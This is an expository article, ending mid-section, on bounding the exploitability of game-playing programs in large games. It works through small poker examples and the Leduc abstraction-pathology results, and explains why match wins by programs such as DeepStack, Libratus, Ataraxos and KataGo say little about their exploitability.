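# Upper Bounds on Exploitability in Games Too Large to Solve

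## What exploitability is, and why it is easier to bound from below

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than the game's normal result a perfect opponent can win against it, on average, when the opponent knows the strategy in full and the strategy stays fixed. The measure applies to two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins whatever the other loses, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. If a strategy's exploitability is zero, no opponent can average more than the normal result against it. Researchers who build game-playing programs care about exploitability because it does not depend on which opponents a program has faced.

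A computer can calculate exploitability exactly for a small game, but not for no-limit poker, Go, StarCraft or Stratego (a board game with hidden pieces), so researchers use bounds instead. A lower bound is a value that exploitability can't be below, and one successful counter-strategy is enough to establish it. An upper bound is a value that exploitability can't exceed. Establishing one requires a proof that covers every possible counter-strategy, including untried ones, so it is much easier to prove that a program can be beaten than that it can't.

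### Trees, information sets and equilibrium

Game theorists draw a game with several moves as a tree. At each branching point, either a player chooses an action or a chance event occurs, such as the deal of a card, and each branch is one possible outcome. Each leaf is a possible end of the game, with a payoff for each player. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero at every leaf.

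Poker players do not see each other's cards, so the player to move usually cannot tell which of several points in the tree the game has reached. An information set is a group of points that look identical to the player who must act there. Many authors call this a "decision point". A player's strategy gives a probability for each legal action at each of that player's information sets. The probabilities must be the same at every point in a set because the player cannot tell those points apart.

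A best response to a fixed strategy is the counter-strategy that wins the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, which means that each is a best response to the other. Two-player zero-sum games have a special property here, the minimax theorem. Write $u_1(s_1,s_2)$ for player 1's average winnings when player 1 uses strategy $s_1$ and player 2 uses $s_2$. Then

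$$v^* = \max_{s_1}\min_{s_2} u_1(s_1,s_2) = \min_{s_2}\max_{s_1} u_1(s_1,s_2).$$

The number $v^*$ is the game value for player 1. Player 1 can guarantee at least this much on average, whatever the opponent does, and player 2 can hold player 1 to it. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, define exploitability from there:

$$e_1(s_1) = b_2(s_1) + v^*,$$

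where $b_2(s_1)$ is what player 2 wins with a best response to $s_1$. The plus sign looks odd at first. Against perfect play, player 2 can get no more than $-v^*$, so the excess is $b_2(s_1) - (-v^*)$. For a strategy $s_2$ of player 2 the sign flips, and $e_2(s_2) = b_1(s_2) - v^*$. Neither quantity is ever negative, and both strategies in an equilibrium have exploitability zero.

### A game with three cards

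The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king (J, Q, K). Players A and B each put one chip in the pot and take one card. A looks at the card and either bets one more chip or checks, which means betting nothing. If A checks, the players show their cards and the higher card takes the pot. If A bets, B can either fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card takes the pot. A player gains or loses one chip after a check or a fold, and two after a call. B has three information sets, one for each card B may hold when facing a bet, and each contains two possible deals.

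Billingham, in *Bluffing and exploitation*, works through this game with an ace, king and queen in place of K, Q and J. Most of the decisions are obvious. B calls a bet with K and folds J. A bets with K, hoping for a call, and checks with Q, because B would call only with the better card. The remaining decisions are how often A should bluff with J and how often B should call with Q. If A always bluffs, B should call; if B always calls, A should stop bluffing; if A stops, B should stop calling, and then bluffing becomes profitable again. At equilibrium, A bluffs with J one time in three and B calls with Q one time in three. When B holds Q and faces a bet from this A, A has K three times out of four. Calling then loses one chip on average, the same as folding, so B can't gain by calling more or less often. A wins 1/18 of a chip per hand at this equilibrium, which is $v^*$. A has this edge because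 A can check a queen and go straight to the showdown, while B can't.

Now suppose that A bets with every card. B can find the best response by considering its three information sets separately. With K, calling wins two chips. With J, calling loses two, so B folds and loses one. With Q, A is equally likely to hold K or J, so calling averages zero, which beats folding. B therefore calls with K and Q and wins an average of (2 + 0 − 1)/3 = 1/3 of a chip per hand. A's exploitability is 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18.

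A less capable B might call only with K. That counter-strategy wins two chips a third of the time and loses one otherwise, averaging zero. A perfect A would have taken 1/18 from B, so breaking even proves that A's exploitability is at least 1/18. The actual figure is 6/18 higher.

We can get an upper bound by letting B look at A's card before deciding. B then calls with the higher card and folds with the lower one, and wins (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. B could ignore the extra information, so no counter-strategy in the real game does better than this. Hence A's exploitability is at most 1/2 + 1/18 = 10/18, which is not very far from the true value here.

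The same relaxation gives a loose bound for A's equilibrium strategy, which bets K, checks Q, and bets J one time in three. If B can see A's card, B folds every time A bets the king, calls every time A bluffs, and wins 1/9 of a chip per hand. The bound is then 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6, but the true exploitability is zero. The equilibrium strategy works because B cannot tell the king from the bluff, and in the relaxed game B can.

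### One counter-strategy against all of them

Written as logic, the two kinds of claim about a strategy $s_1$ are:

- Exploitability is at least $x$: **there is some** counter-strategy $s_2$ with $u_2(s_1,s_2) + v^* \ge x$.
- Exploitability is at most $x$: **for every** counter-strategy $s_2$, $u_2(s_1,s_2) + v^* \le x$.

One can show that a program's exploitability is at least some amount by producing a counter-strategy that wins that much against it, however the counter-strategy was found. Anyone who doubts the claim can play the counter-strategy against the program for enough hands and count the chips. Testing counter-strategies can't prove an upper bound, because even if a million of them fail, an untried one might still win everything.

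Best-response winnings are a maximum over a set of counter-strategies. Searching only part of the set gives a lower bound on that maximum, and enlarging the set, as when B sees A's card, gives an upper bound. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), a paper on algorithms that build up a list of strategies round by round, expresses exploitability in the full game as exploitability measured against the strategies found so far, plus a remainder that is never negative. Evaluating that remainder requires an exact best response in the full game, or a response with a certified error. In the three-card game, if the list contains only "call with K", the measured exploitability is 1/18 and the remainder is 6/18.

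Training a stronger attacker narrows the gap between measured and true exploitability, but the result is still a lower bound. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains neural networks to beat Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and treats their winnings as a lower bound because a better exploiter may exist. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems of many interacting agents, trains three attackers by different methods, keeps whichever does best, and also labels the result a lower bound.

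An upper bound can come from an exact best response, from a relaxation like the peek at A's card, or from another proof that accounts for the unexplored counter-strategies, such as a certificate that covers only part of the tree. Relaxations take little compute and never underestimate exploitability, but they can be loose where a tight bound would be most useful. The peek, for example, gives a bound of 1/6 for the equilibrium strategy, whose exploitability is zero.

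### Both seats, and a yardstick from poker

The formula for exploitability contains $v^*$, which is awkward. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that computing the game value is in general as hard as computing an optimal strategy, so nobody has it for a game too large to solve. But a poker program needs a strategy for each seat, say $s_1$ and $s_2$, and in the sum over both seats the unknown cancels:

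$$e_1(s_1) + e_2(s_2) = b_2(s_1) + v^* + b_1(s_2) - v^* = b_2(s_1) + b_1(s_2).$$

In the three-card game, take a program that always bets as A and calls only with K as B. The best response to its play as A wins 1/3. The best response to its play as B bluffs with every jack and wins 1/6. These winnings add up to 1/2, the same total as the two exploitabilities, 7/18 and 2/18, so the total can be calculated without knowing that the game's value is 1/18.

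Authors treat the sum differently. Timbers and colleagues call it NashConv and call half of it "exploitability". Johanson, Waugh and colleagues also halve it in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, which gives the average loss per hand when players swap seats. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) halves it too. Figures from two papers may differ by a factor of two because of the definition alone.

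Most of the numbers in this field come from Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. Both players must bet to start the pot, one putting in a big blind and the other a small blind half as large. In limit hold'em, the size and number of bets are fixed. In no-limit, players may bet any amount from a minimum up to all their remaining chips. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g (also mb/g or mBB/h).

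A player who folds every hand loses the big blind in one seat and half of it in the other, an average of 0.75 big blinds per game, or 750 mbb/g. A program whose only proven upper bound is above 750 therefore has a worse guarantee than a player who always folds. Some strategies are actually more exploitable than always folding. Johanson and colleagues computed that, in limit hold'em, always calling is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/g and always raising for 3,698. For comparison, they cite a professional's rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

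### What a best response costs to compute

A best response is a strategy that achieves the maximum value over all counter-strategies, and even toy games have an enormous number of these. Bowling, Burch and colleagues report in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets but more than 10<sup>86</sup> deterministic strategies.

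Computing a best response doesn't require listing them. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the standard method, a single pass from the leaves of the game tree to the root. A leaf returns its payoff. Where chance or the fixed strategy acts, the algorithm averages the values below, weighted by their probabilities. Where the responder acts, it takes the action with the highest value. When cards are hidden, the responder must choose a single action for the whole information set, so the algorithm tracks how likely the fixed strategy is to have arrived at each hidden possibility and picks the action with the best weighted total. B's decision with the queen was a calculation of this kind. Because the pass always picks one action, some best response never randomises, even when the equilibrium does.

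The running time therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Compact encodings also help. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) released software that stores each of five benchmark games in a form roughly a thousand times smaller than its tree and computes exact exploitability on ordinary hardware.

The game trees people want to search are hard to search because of their size. Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting every state of limit hold'em once would take ten years at three billion states per second, and limit hold'em is one of the smaller games. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, later counted the exact sizes of the games used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted the exact number of legal Go positions.

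| Game | What the count covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | information sets | 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| No-limit hold'em, blinds of 1 and 2 dollars, 400 dollars each | information sets | 1.39 × 10<sup>48</sup> |
| No-limit hold'em, blinds of 50 and 100 dollars, 20,000 dollars each | information sets | 6.38 × 10<sup>161</sup> |
| Go, 19 × 19 board | legal board positions | about 10<sup>170</sup> |

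In both no-limit games in the table, each player starts with 200 big blinds, so to a human they are practically the same game. The larger one is over 10<sup>113</sup> times bigger only because players bet in whole dollars, and a stack of 20,000 dollars allows far more bet sizes than a stack of 400. Papers usually give the larger game's size as 10<sup>160</sup>, which is about what remains after merging hands that differ only in the naming of suits. The Go figure counts boards, and many different sequences of moves lead to the same board, so Go's game tree is larger than that figure. Even a linear-time algorithm would be too slow for games of these sizes.

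### When the opponent is a program

A strategy for a game with 10<sup>160</sup> decision points is stored as code or neural network weights rather than as a table, and its move in a given situation is computed when needed. Could an attacker find the best response to the strategy from that compact description without traversing the game tree?

Timbers and colleagues note that fixing one player's strategy turns the game into a simpler, single-agent environment, so standard reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can look for a good counter-strategy. It may not find the best one, and hardness results from several areas of research bear on whether it can.

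Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) prove the closest result in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. They study games that move among a modest number of states visible to both players, with an attacker who can only play against a fixed, unknown opponent. If the opponent's choices depend only on the current state, the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem and can solve it efficiently. If the choices may depend on the whole history of play, learning even an approximate best response is as hard as learning parity with noise, which means recovering a hidden rule about whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number when some of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm exists for that problem. Yet Bai and colleagues can efficiently learn an approximate Nash equilibrium in these same games, so learning to play well can be easier than learning the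 best response to an opponent who plays badly in a complicated way.

Finding a best response can be hard even when the attacker has a full description of the opponent's strategy. *Contested Logistics* (2024) analyses a game in which one side routes supplies through a network and the other tries to cut it. The network is a short description of an enormous set of plans, and finding the supplier's best response is NP-hard even against an explicitly listed mix of interdiction plans. Best responses can also be hard to find outside zero-sum games. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people respond to a classifier when they know only a probability distribution over $n$ candidates for it. If they can learn about those candidates only by querying an oracle, finding the best response can take on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ queries.

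All of these are worst-case results about specially constructed problems. They do not establish that the network in a particular Go program is hard to exploit, and it may well be easy. They do weaken the inference from a failed attack to the absence of a weakness, because an attack can also fail when a weakness exists but is hard to find.

If a perfect Go program were altered to resign after one particular sequence of thirty moves that its opponent could bring about, almost any test would miss the flaw, but the best response would win every game. Timbers and colleagues criticize exploitability as a measure for a related reason, which is that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. The problem is somewhat less severe in poker, because a weakness that appears only with rare cards adds little to the average loss.

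### Abstraction, blueprints and CFR

Designers of poker programs have long coped with the size of the game by building a smaller game that resembles it, solving that, and playing the solution. The smaller game is called an abstraction. Designers make it by merging information sets (card abstraction), leaving out actions (betting abstraction), or both. Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe both kinds in Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus may treat a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight as the same hand, and it considers between one and 14 bet sizes at any decision, on the grounds that betting $201 is hardly different from betting $200.

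Opponents can bet amounts that aren't on the list. If Pluribus has prepared for bets of $100 and $200 and somebody bets $150, it needs some way to respond. A translation is a rule that maps a real bet to one in the abstraction. When an early bet is only slightly off the list, Pluribus rounds it to a nearby size. Otherwise, it computes a new response during play. Its blueprint is the strategy for the whole game that it computes beforehand.

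Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, is the usual algorithm for computing a blueprint. Two copies of a strategy play each other, at first at random. After each round, the algorithm calculates how much more the player would have won by taking each action at each information set instead of following the current strategy. It adds up these differences over time, and the running totals are the regrets. In the next round, actions with larger positive regret get more probability. If B has been calling too often in the three-card game, regret builds up for checking with the jack, and A bluffs less. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies from all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets, which is much less than earlier methods needed but still far too much for full-size poker. Johanson calculated that a standard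 CFR run would need 523 terabytes for full limit hold'em and about 10<sup>138</sup> yottabytes for the largest no-limit game. A yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

CFR approaches an equilibrium of whatever game it runs on. If that game is an abstraction, the guarantee covers only opponents who are also restricted to the abstraction. Suppose A bets with every card, as before, and an abstraction merges B's jack and queen, so that B must treat them alike. B can fold both, for (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, or call with both, for (2 + 0 − 2)/3 = 0, so the best B can do within the abstraction is break even. In the real game, B can win 1/3 by calling with the queen and folding the jack. Computing a best response within an abstraction searches only some of B's strategies, so the winnings it finds are also just a lower bound on A's exploitability.

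### Three or more players

Nearly all of this depends on having two players with opposed interests. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for that case, and extends it to more players as the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. A value of zero still means a Nash equilibrium, but it no longer means that a player's strategy is safe, because the gain is measured with everyone else's strategy held fixed.

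Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space evenly, so players who each compute an equilibrium separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. A player can therefore lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy, as Facebook AI put it in its announcement of Pluribus. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined.

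The same thing happens in poker. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied a three-player, four-card version of the J-Q-K game. They found a family of equilibria in which the second player can shift up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third without reducing their own profit or leaving equilibrium, and the first player cannot prevent it. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found a similar freedom to transfer profit in an even smaller game.

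CFR also loses its guarantee of approaching a Nash equilibrium in games with more than two players. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) proves a bound on losses against new opponents for games that are close to a sum of separate two-player games, provided a further stability condition holds. The paper conjectures that Texas hold'em is such a game, but its poker evidence comes from Leduc poker.

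## What winning matches does and does not show

Most of the evidence that reaches the public comes from matches against human experts. A match is a sample of how one strategy does against another. Suppose the two sides alternate seats, so that the game value cancels, and let $w$ be what the opponent wins per game in the long run. The program's exploitability, averaged over the seats, is then

$$e = w + d,$$

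where $d$ is the opponent's shortfall, meaning how much more a best response would have won. The shortfall is never negative. If the program loses, $w$ is positive and exploitability is at least $w$. If the program wins, $w$ is negative, and since nobody knows $d$, exploitability could still be zero or enormous. A wider margin of victory doesn't help, because a worse opponent lowers $w$ and raises $d$ by the same amount.

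In the three-card game, suppose player A bets with every card and player B always folds to a bet. A wins one chip every hand. Against the same B, A's equilibrium strategy wins only 2/9 of a chip per hand on average, because it checks the queen and most of the jacks and loses some of those showdowns. Anyone choosing between the two strategies by these results would pick always betting, even though its exploitability is 7/18 and the equilibrium strategy's is zero.

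The score in a lost match only estimates $w$, so the lower bound is the bottom of the score's confidence interval. If one side starts with an advantage, the game value no longer cancels and must be subtracted from the opponent's winnings.

### Poker professionals against DeepStack and Libratus

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested DeepStack, a program that recomputes its strategy for two-player no-limit hold'em at every decision. It always computes the same probabilities in the same situation, so its strategy counts as fixed. They recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries and asked each to play 3,000 hands over four weeks, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three. Eleven players finished all their hands. Over 44,852 hands in total, DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, give or take 220.

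Most of that uncertainty comes from luck, and the researchers removed much of it with a method called AIVAT. AIVAT estimates how much each deal and each random choice by DeepStack helped or hurt its score, and corrects for that without biasing the average. The corrected figure was 486 mbb/g, give or take 40.

The correction matters most for the individual results. Martin Sturc, the top finisher, won 515 mbb/g from DeepStack in actual chips, more than ten times what professionals consider a good margin. The uncertainty was 575 mbb/g either way, so luck alone could explain his win, and it does not establish a lower bound on exploitability. After the correction, DeepStack was ahead of Sturc by 70 mbb/g, plus or minus 119. Another player, Mike Phan, won over 11 big blinds per hand, but played only 32 hands.

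Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Their own program, Libratus, played four professionals who did: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g and beat each of the four. The p-value was 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent.

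However, Libratus changed during the match. Overnight it computed responses to first-round bet sizes that the humans used often and its abstraction covered poorly, and in the morning it added the finished ones to its blueprint. A bet size that was profitable for a professional one day might not be the next. This is a sensible way to win a match, but exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, and the final score combines results against a series of slightly different ones.

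The players did have one advantage: they could draw conclusions from how long Libratus took to act, while Libratus had to ignore their timing. Sandholm and Brown (2017) explained this in a question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series*. They also said that Libratus only approximated equilibrium play, and they did not offer the match as proof of low exploitability.

### StarCraft and Stratego

In 2019, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, played anonymously on the game's public ladder against people who had agreed that they might meet it. The final version played 30 games with each of the game's three races and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. This is good evidence of skill against the players on the ladder. But each game there is a one-off, and a player who doesn't know that the opponent is a program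 with a fixed strategy has no reason to look for a trick that would work repeatedly.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, which had a similar test. It won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues give several reasons to discount that record. Most strong players had left Gravon by then. Those who remained did not know they were facing a program or that an official evaluation was under way, so they may not have tried their hardest and certainly weren't looking for exploits. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

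Sokota and colleagues designed the evaluation of their Stratego program, Ataraxos, to avoid these problems. Its opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games over three weeks, with time to prepare between games, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

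Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported that Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, and that *Nature* has since published the work. Counting draws as half, Ataraxos scored 85%, almost the same as DeepNash's 84% on Gravon, but in a far more demanding test. If the games had been independent, two equal players would produce a result this lopsided less than three times in 10,000. Sokota and colleagues note that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer was changing his approach as he went. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

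With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, Niemeijer averaged −0.7 per game against Ataraxos. No Stratego strategy can lose more than 1 per game, so as a bound, the match allows Ataraxos's exploitability to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The single game that Niemeijer won doesn't narrow this range. Good Stratego requires random choices, and pieces are hidden, so even a perfect player sometimes guesses wrong. The DeepNash paper makes this point about losses to weak programs, some of which would occur even at an exact equilibrium. Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs, and the few games it didn't win don't show that those programs had found a weakness.

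### Shin Jin-seo's two wins with a handicap

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo two games to one. According to Lee (2026), in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*, Shin placed two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He had five hours for each game plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Shin lost the first game, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

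The Korean headline opens with "Humans beat AI" and mentions the handicap only near its end, so a reader who saw a shortened version could easily think the games were even. Guancha's Chinese report on the same series, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), mentions the two-stone handicap at the start of its headline.

A two-stone handicap is equivalent to White passing on the first turn of an ordinary game, and with perfect play on both sides, Black should win from there. White may lose such a game without making a mistake, so the loss establishes no exploitability once the game value is subtracted. The score in Shin's deciding game against KataGo also suggests this. According to Guancha, Shin began about 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and finished 11.5 points ahead. If the estimate is right, KataGo gained about seven points on him while losing. This does not reflect badly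 on Shin, who needed only to win and had said beforehand that he meant to avoid fights and protect his territory.

The games also tested KataGo in positions it would almost never reach in an even game, where it doesn't pass on its first move. They therefore couldn't reveal a weakness in its even-game openings, and any weakness they did reveal might be irrelevant to even games.

The result is still impressive. Guancha cites Korean press reports that KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones, and that most observers would have counted a single win for Shin as a success. But games without a handicap are more relevant to KataGo's exploitability, and researchers have trained attackers that beat strong Go programs in such games. Lee Sedol's one win in five games against AlphaGo in 2016 bears more directly on exploitability than Shin's two wins, because Lee had no handicap.

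### Beating the field and being hard to beat

A player who beats the champion can still lose to someone the champion beats. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. A relation like this is called non-transitive, and it makes conclusions harder to draw from matches because players can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

If 80% of the entrants in a rock-paper-scissors tournament always play scissors, 10% always play rock and 10% always play paper, a program that always plays rock averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The equilibrium strategy, which picks each option a third of the time, averages zero against every opponent, including the program that always plays rock. That program wins the tournament easily, but it is as exploitable as a strategy can be, because anyone who plays paper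 beats it every time. Moravčík and colleagues compare nearly the same two strategies to explain why they don't judge DeepStack by head-to-head results alone.

The poker programs Slumbot and Act1 finished within 20 mbb/g of each other when they played head to head, but a simple counter-strategy indicated that Slumbot was about 1,300 mbb/g more exploitable than Act1. Researchers could calculate exploitability exactly in limit hold'em, and they found no clear relationship between it and the programs' tournament results.

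A designer can improve a program's match results while making it more exploitable. Brown and Sandholm first played Libratus's blueprint against Baby Tartanian8, the previous champion program, and it lost by 8 mbb/g. They then removed actions the blueprint chose very rarely and made similar adjustments in the last two betting rounds, and the blueprint won by 18 mbb/g. The margins of error overlap, but Brown and Sandholm say that removing rare actions generally helps against programs that don't adapt. It also makes the strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They left this adjustment out of the last two rounds in the version that played the humans.

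### How far an expert's search reaches

The best argument for treating some of these matches as evidence about exploitability is that a paid expert looks for weaknesses, while ladder players and fixed programs don't. Niemeijer knew that any trick he found would keep working, and he had weeks to find one. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought this put Ataraxos at a large disadvantage. If Ataraxos had a weakness that a top player could spot and repeat within a few games, Niemeijer would probably have done better than one win in 20. In poker, the professionals' bet sizes were informative enough to guide Libratus's repairs.

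Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, provides more evidence of this kind. Niemeijer first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that chose its moves without searching ahead. He won 21, lost 26 and drew three. He then played 50 more against the full program, which arranged its pieces in the same way and had a similar style. Despite what he had learned, he won only 14, lost 31 and drew five. The added search probably accounts for much of the change, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows no sign of an exploit that he could carry over from the first series.

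The incentives were weaker in the poker matches. Each of Libratus's four opponents was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was split according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. A discovery that helped all four equally would have earned none of them anything extra. DeepStack's opponents competed for three prizes, and the software let them play up to four games at once.

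A bigger problem is that experts get very noisy feedback. For the professionals who played all 3,000 hands against DeepStack, the uncertainty in actual chips won or lost ranged from about 575 to 1,020 mbb/g. A player who had found a way to win 500 mbb/g could not have told from the chips whether it worked. In Stratego, 20 games are enough to notice a trick that nearly always wins, but not to distinguish one that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 45%. Experts can reason about why a trick ought to work, which helps, but they cannot replay a position thousands of times or see the program's probabilities.

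Human opponents may miss large weaknesses in a program. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, an earlier no-limit program built by abstraction, by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. Commentators called that margin huge, although Moravčík and colleagues note that even 80,000 hands may not be enough to show which side is better. Researchers later gave a simple counter-strategy access to the action probabilities of four competition programs that also relied on abstraction, and it beat each of them by more than 3,000 mbb/g.

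## Small-game experiments: a finer abstraction can be more exploitable

The usual way to improve a program built by abstraction, such as Claudico, was to solve a larger abstraction. A larger abstraction keeps more of poker's detail, so its equilibrium ought to be closer to an equilibrium of the full game. Competition results seemed to support this assumption. Waugh (2009), in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, notes that, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest abstract game had won the annual computer poker competition every year, and that nobody had questioned the assumption.

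Waugh and colleagues tested whether finer abstractions give less exploitable strategies, using a game small enough to measure exploitability exactly. They found that some finer abstractions gave strategies that were more exploitable in the real game than those from coarser ones, and called these cases abstraction pathologies.

### The experiment in Leduc hold'em

Leduc hold'em uses two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round of betting follows. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise the higher private card wins, and equal cards split the pot. In the limit version, bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round.

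Waugh and colleagues chose an abstraction for each player and solved the resulting game by linear programming. They then computed a best response in the full game to the first player's strategy and corrected for the game value. They did not use sampling, so the only error, around a hundred-thousandth of a unit, came from the solver.

Exploitability is measured in millibets per hand (mb/h), where a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet. A small bet is two chips in the limit game, so 272.2 mb/h is a little over half a chip per hand. A player who always folds loses the one-chip ante, or 500 mb/h averaged over the two seats. In the no-limit version a small bet is one chip, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

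In the card experiments, the abstractions merge some of the private cards. For example, a player who can't tell a jack from a queen sees only "king" or "not king" before the shared card appears. All of the abstractions also reduce the shared card to whether it makes a pair, so even the finest, which separates jack, queen and king, is coarser than the real game.

The betting experiments used a no-limit version in which each player has 12 chips after the ante and can choose among 12 bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in. The abstractions kept between one and four of those sizes. Waugh and colleagues mapped the missing bets to the remaining ones with a fixed translation rule, designed so that adding a size always gave a true refinement.

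| First player's abstraction | Exploitability, opponent has the same abstraction | Exploitability, opponent unabstracted |
|---|---|---|
| **Cards (limit)** | | |
| J, Q and K merged | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| J separate, Q and K merged | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| J and Q merged, K separate | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| J, Q and K separate | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| **Bets (no-limit)** | | |
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
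| Pot, twice pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

The middle column shows the normal case, where a designer solves one abstraction for both players. Letting both players tell a jack from a queen raised exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Adding a pot-sized bet to a game that allowed only all-in bets raised exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3. Adding a bet of twice the pot as well lowered it to 255.4, still higher than with all-in bets alone. With four bet sizes it fell to 94.0.

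### Strong and weak monotonicity

A refinement keeps every distinction and action of the coarser abstraction, so every strategy the player had before is still available. The result can still be more exploitable because the solver computes an equilibrium in which the opponent is restricted too, rather than the least exploitable strategy available to the player.

Waugh and colleagues state the assumption in two forms. Under strong monotonicity, every equilibrium strategy of the finer abstract game is no more exploitable than any equilibrium strategy of the coarser one. Under weak monotonicity, this need hold only for the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of each game. Both forms have narrower versions in which only one player's abstraction becomes finer.

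The results in the table refute the strong form. The weak form could still hold, because an abstract game can have many equilibria that are equally good within the abstraction but not in the real game, and the solver returns whichever one it finds. So Waugh and colleagues wrote a second linear program that finds the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of an abstract game.

This made a big difference in some cases. When the first player saw everything and the opponent couldn't tell a queen from a king, the solver found a strategy exploitable for 345.7 mb/h, while the best equilibrium strategy was exploitable for 232.9. But in the finer of the two card games above, the best figure was 357.7, barely better than 359.9 and still well above the 272.2 of the coarser game. Refining the opponent model alone could also increase exploitability. With the first player unabstracted, the best equilibrium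 strategy was exploitable for 328.8 mb/h against an opponent model that merged all three cards, and for 482.7 against one that separated them.

The weak form therefore also fails. Even if it held, it would be of limited use to designers, because finding the best equilibrium strategy takes as much work as solving the game with the opponent unabstracted.

### Two causes in a small matrix game

Waugh and colleagues explain the pathologies with a game in which two players each choose one action simultaneously. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

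| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the row player chooses B. The row player then averages 7 against a, $2+8p$ against b, $8-3p$ against c and $6p$ against d. The strategy guarantees the smallest of these four numbers. This guarantee is largest at $p = 8/9$, where the lines for c and d cross, and its maximum of $16/3$, or about 5.33, is the value of the full game.

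In an abstraction where the column player has only a and b, the row player can get 7 by making b yield at least as much as a, which requires $2+8p \ge 7$. Every $p$ from $5/8$ to 1 is therefore an equilibrium strategy. In the full game, the worst of these, $p = 5/8$, still guarantees 3.75, and the range includes the perfect strategy, $p = 8/9$.

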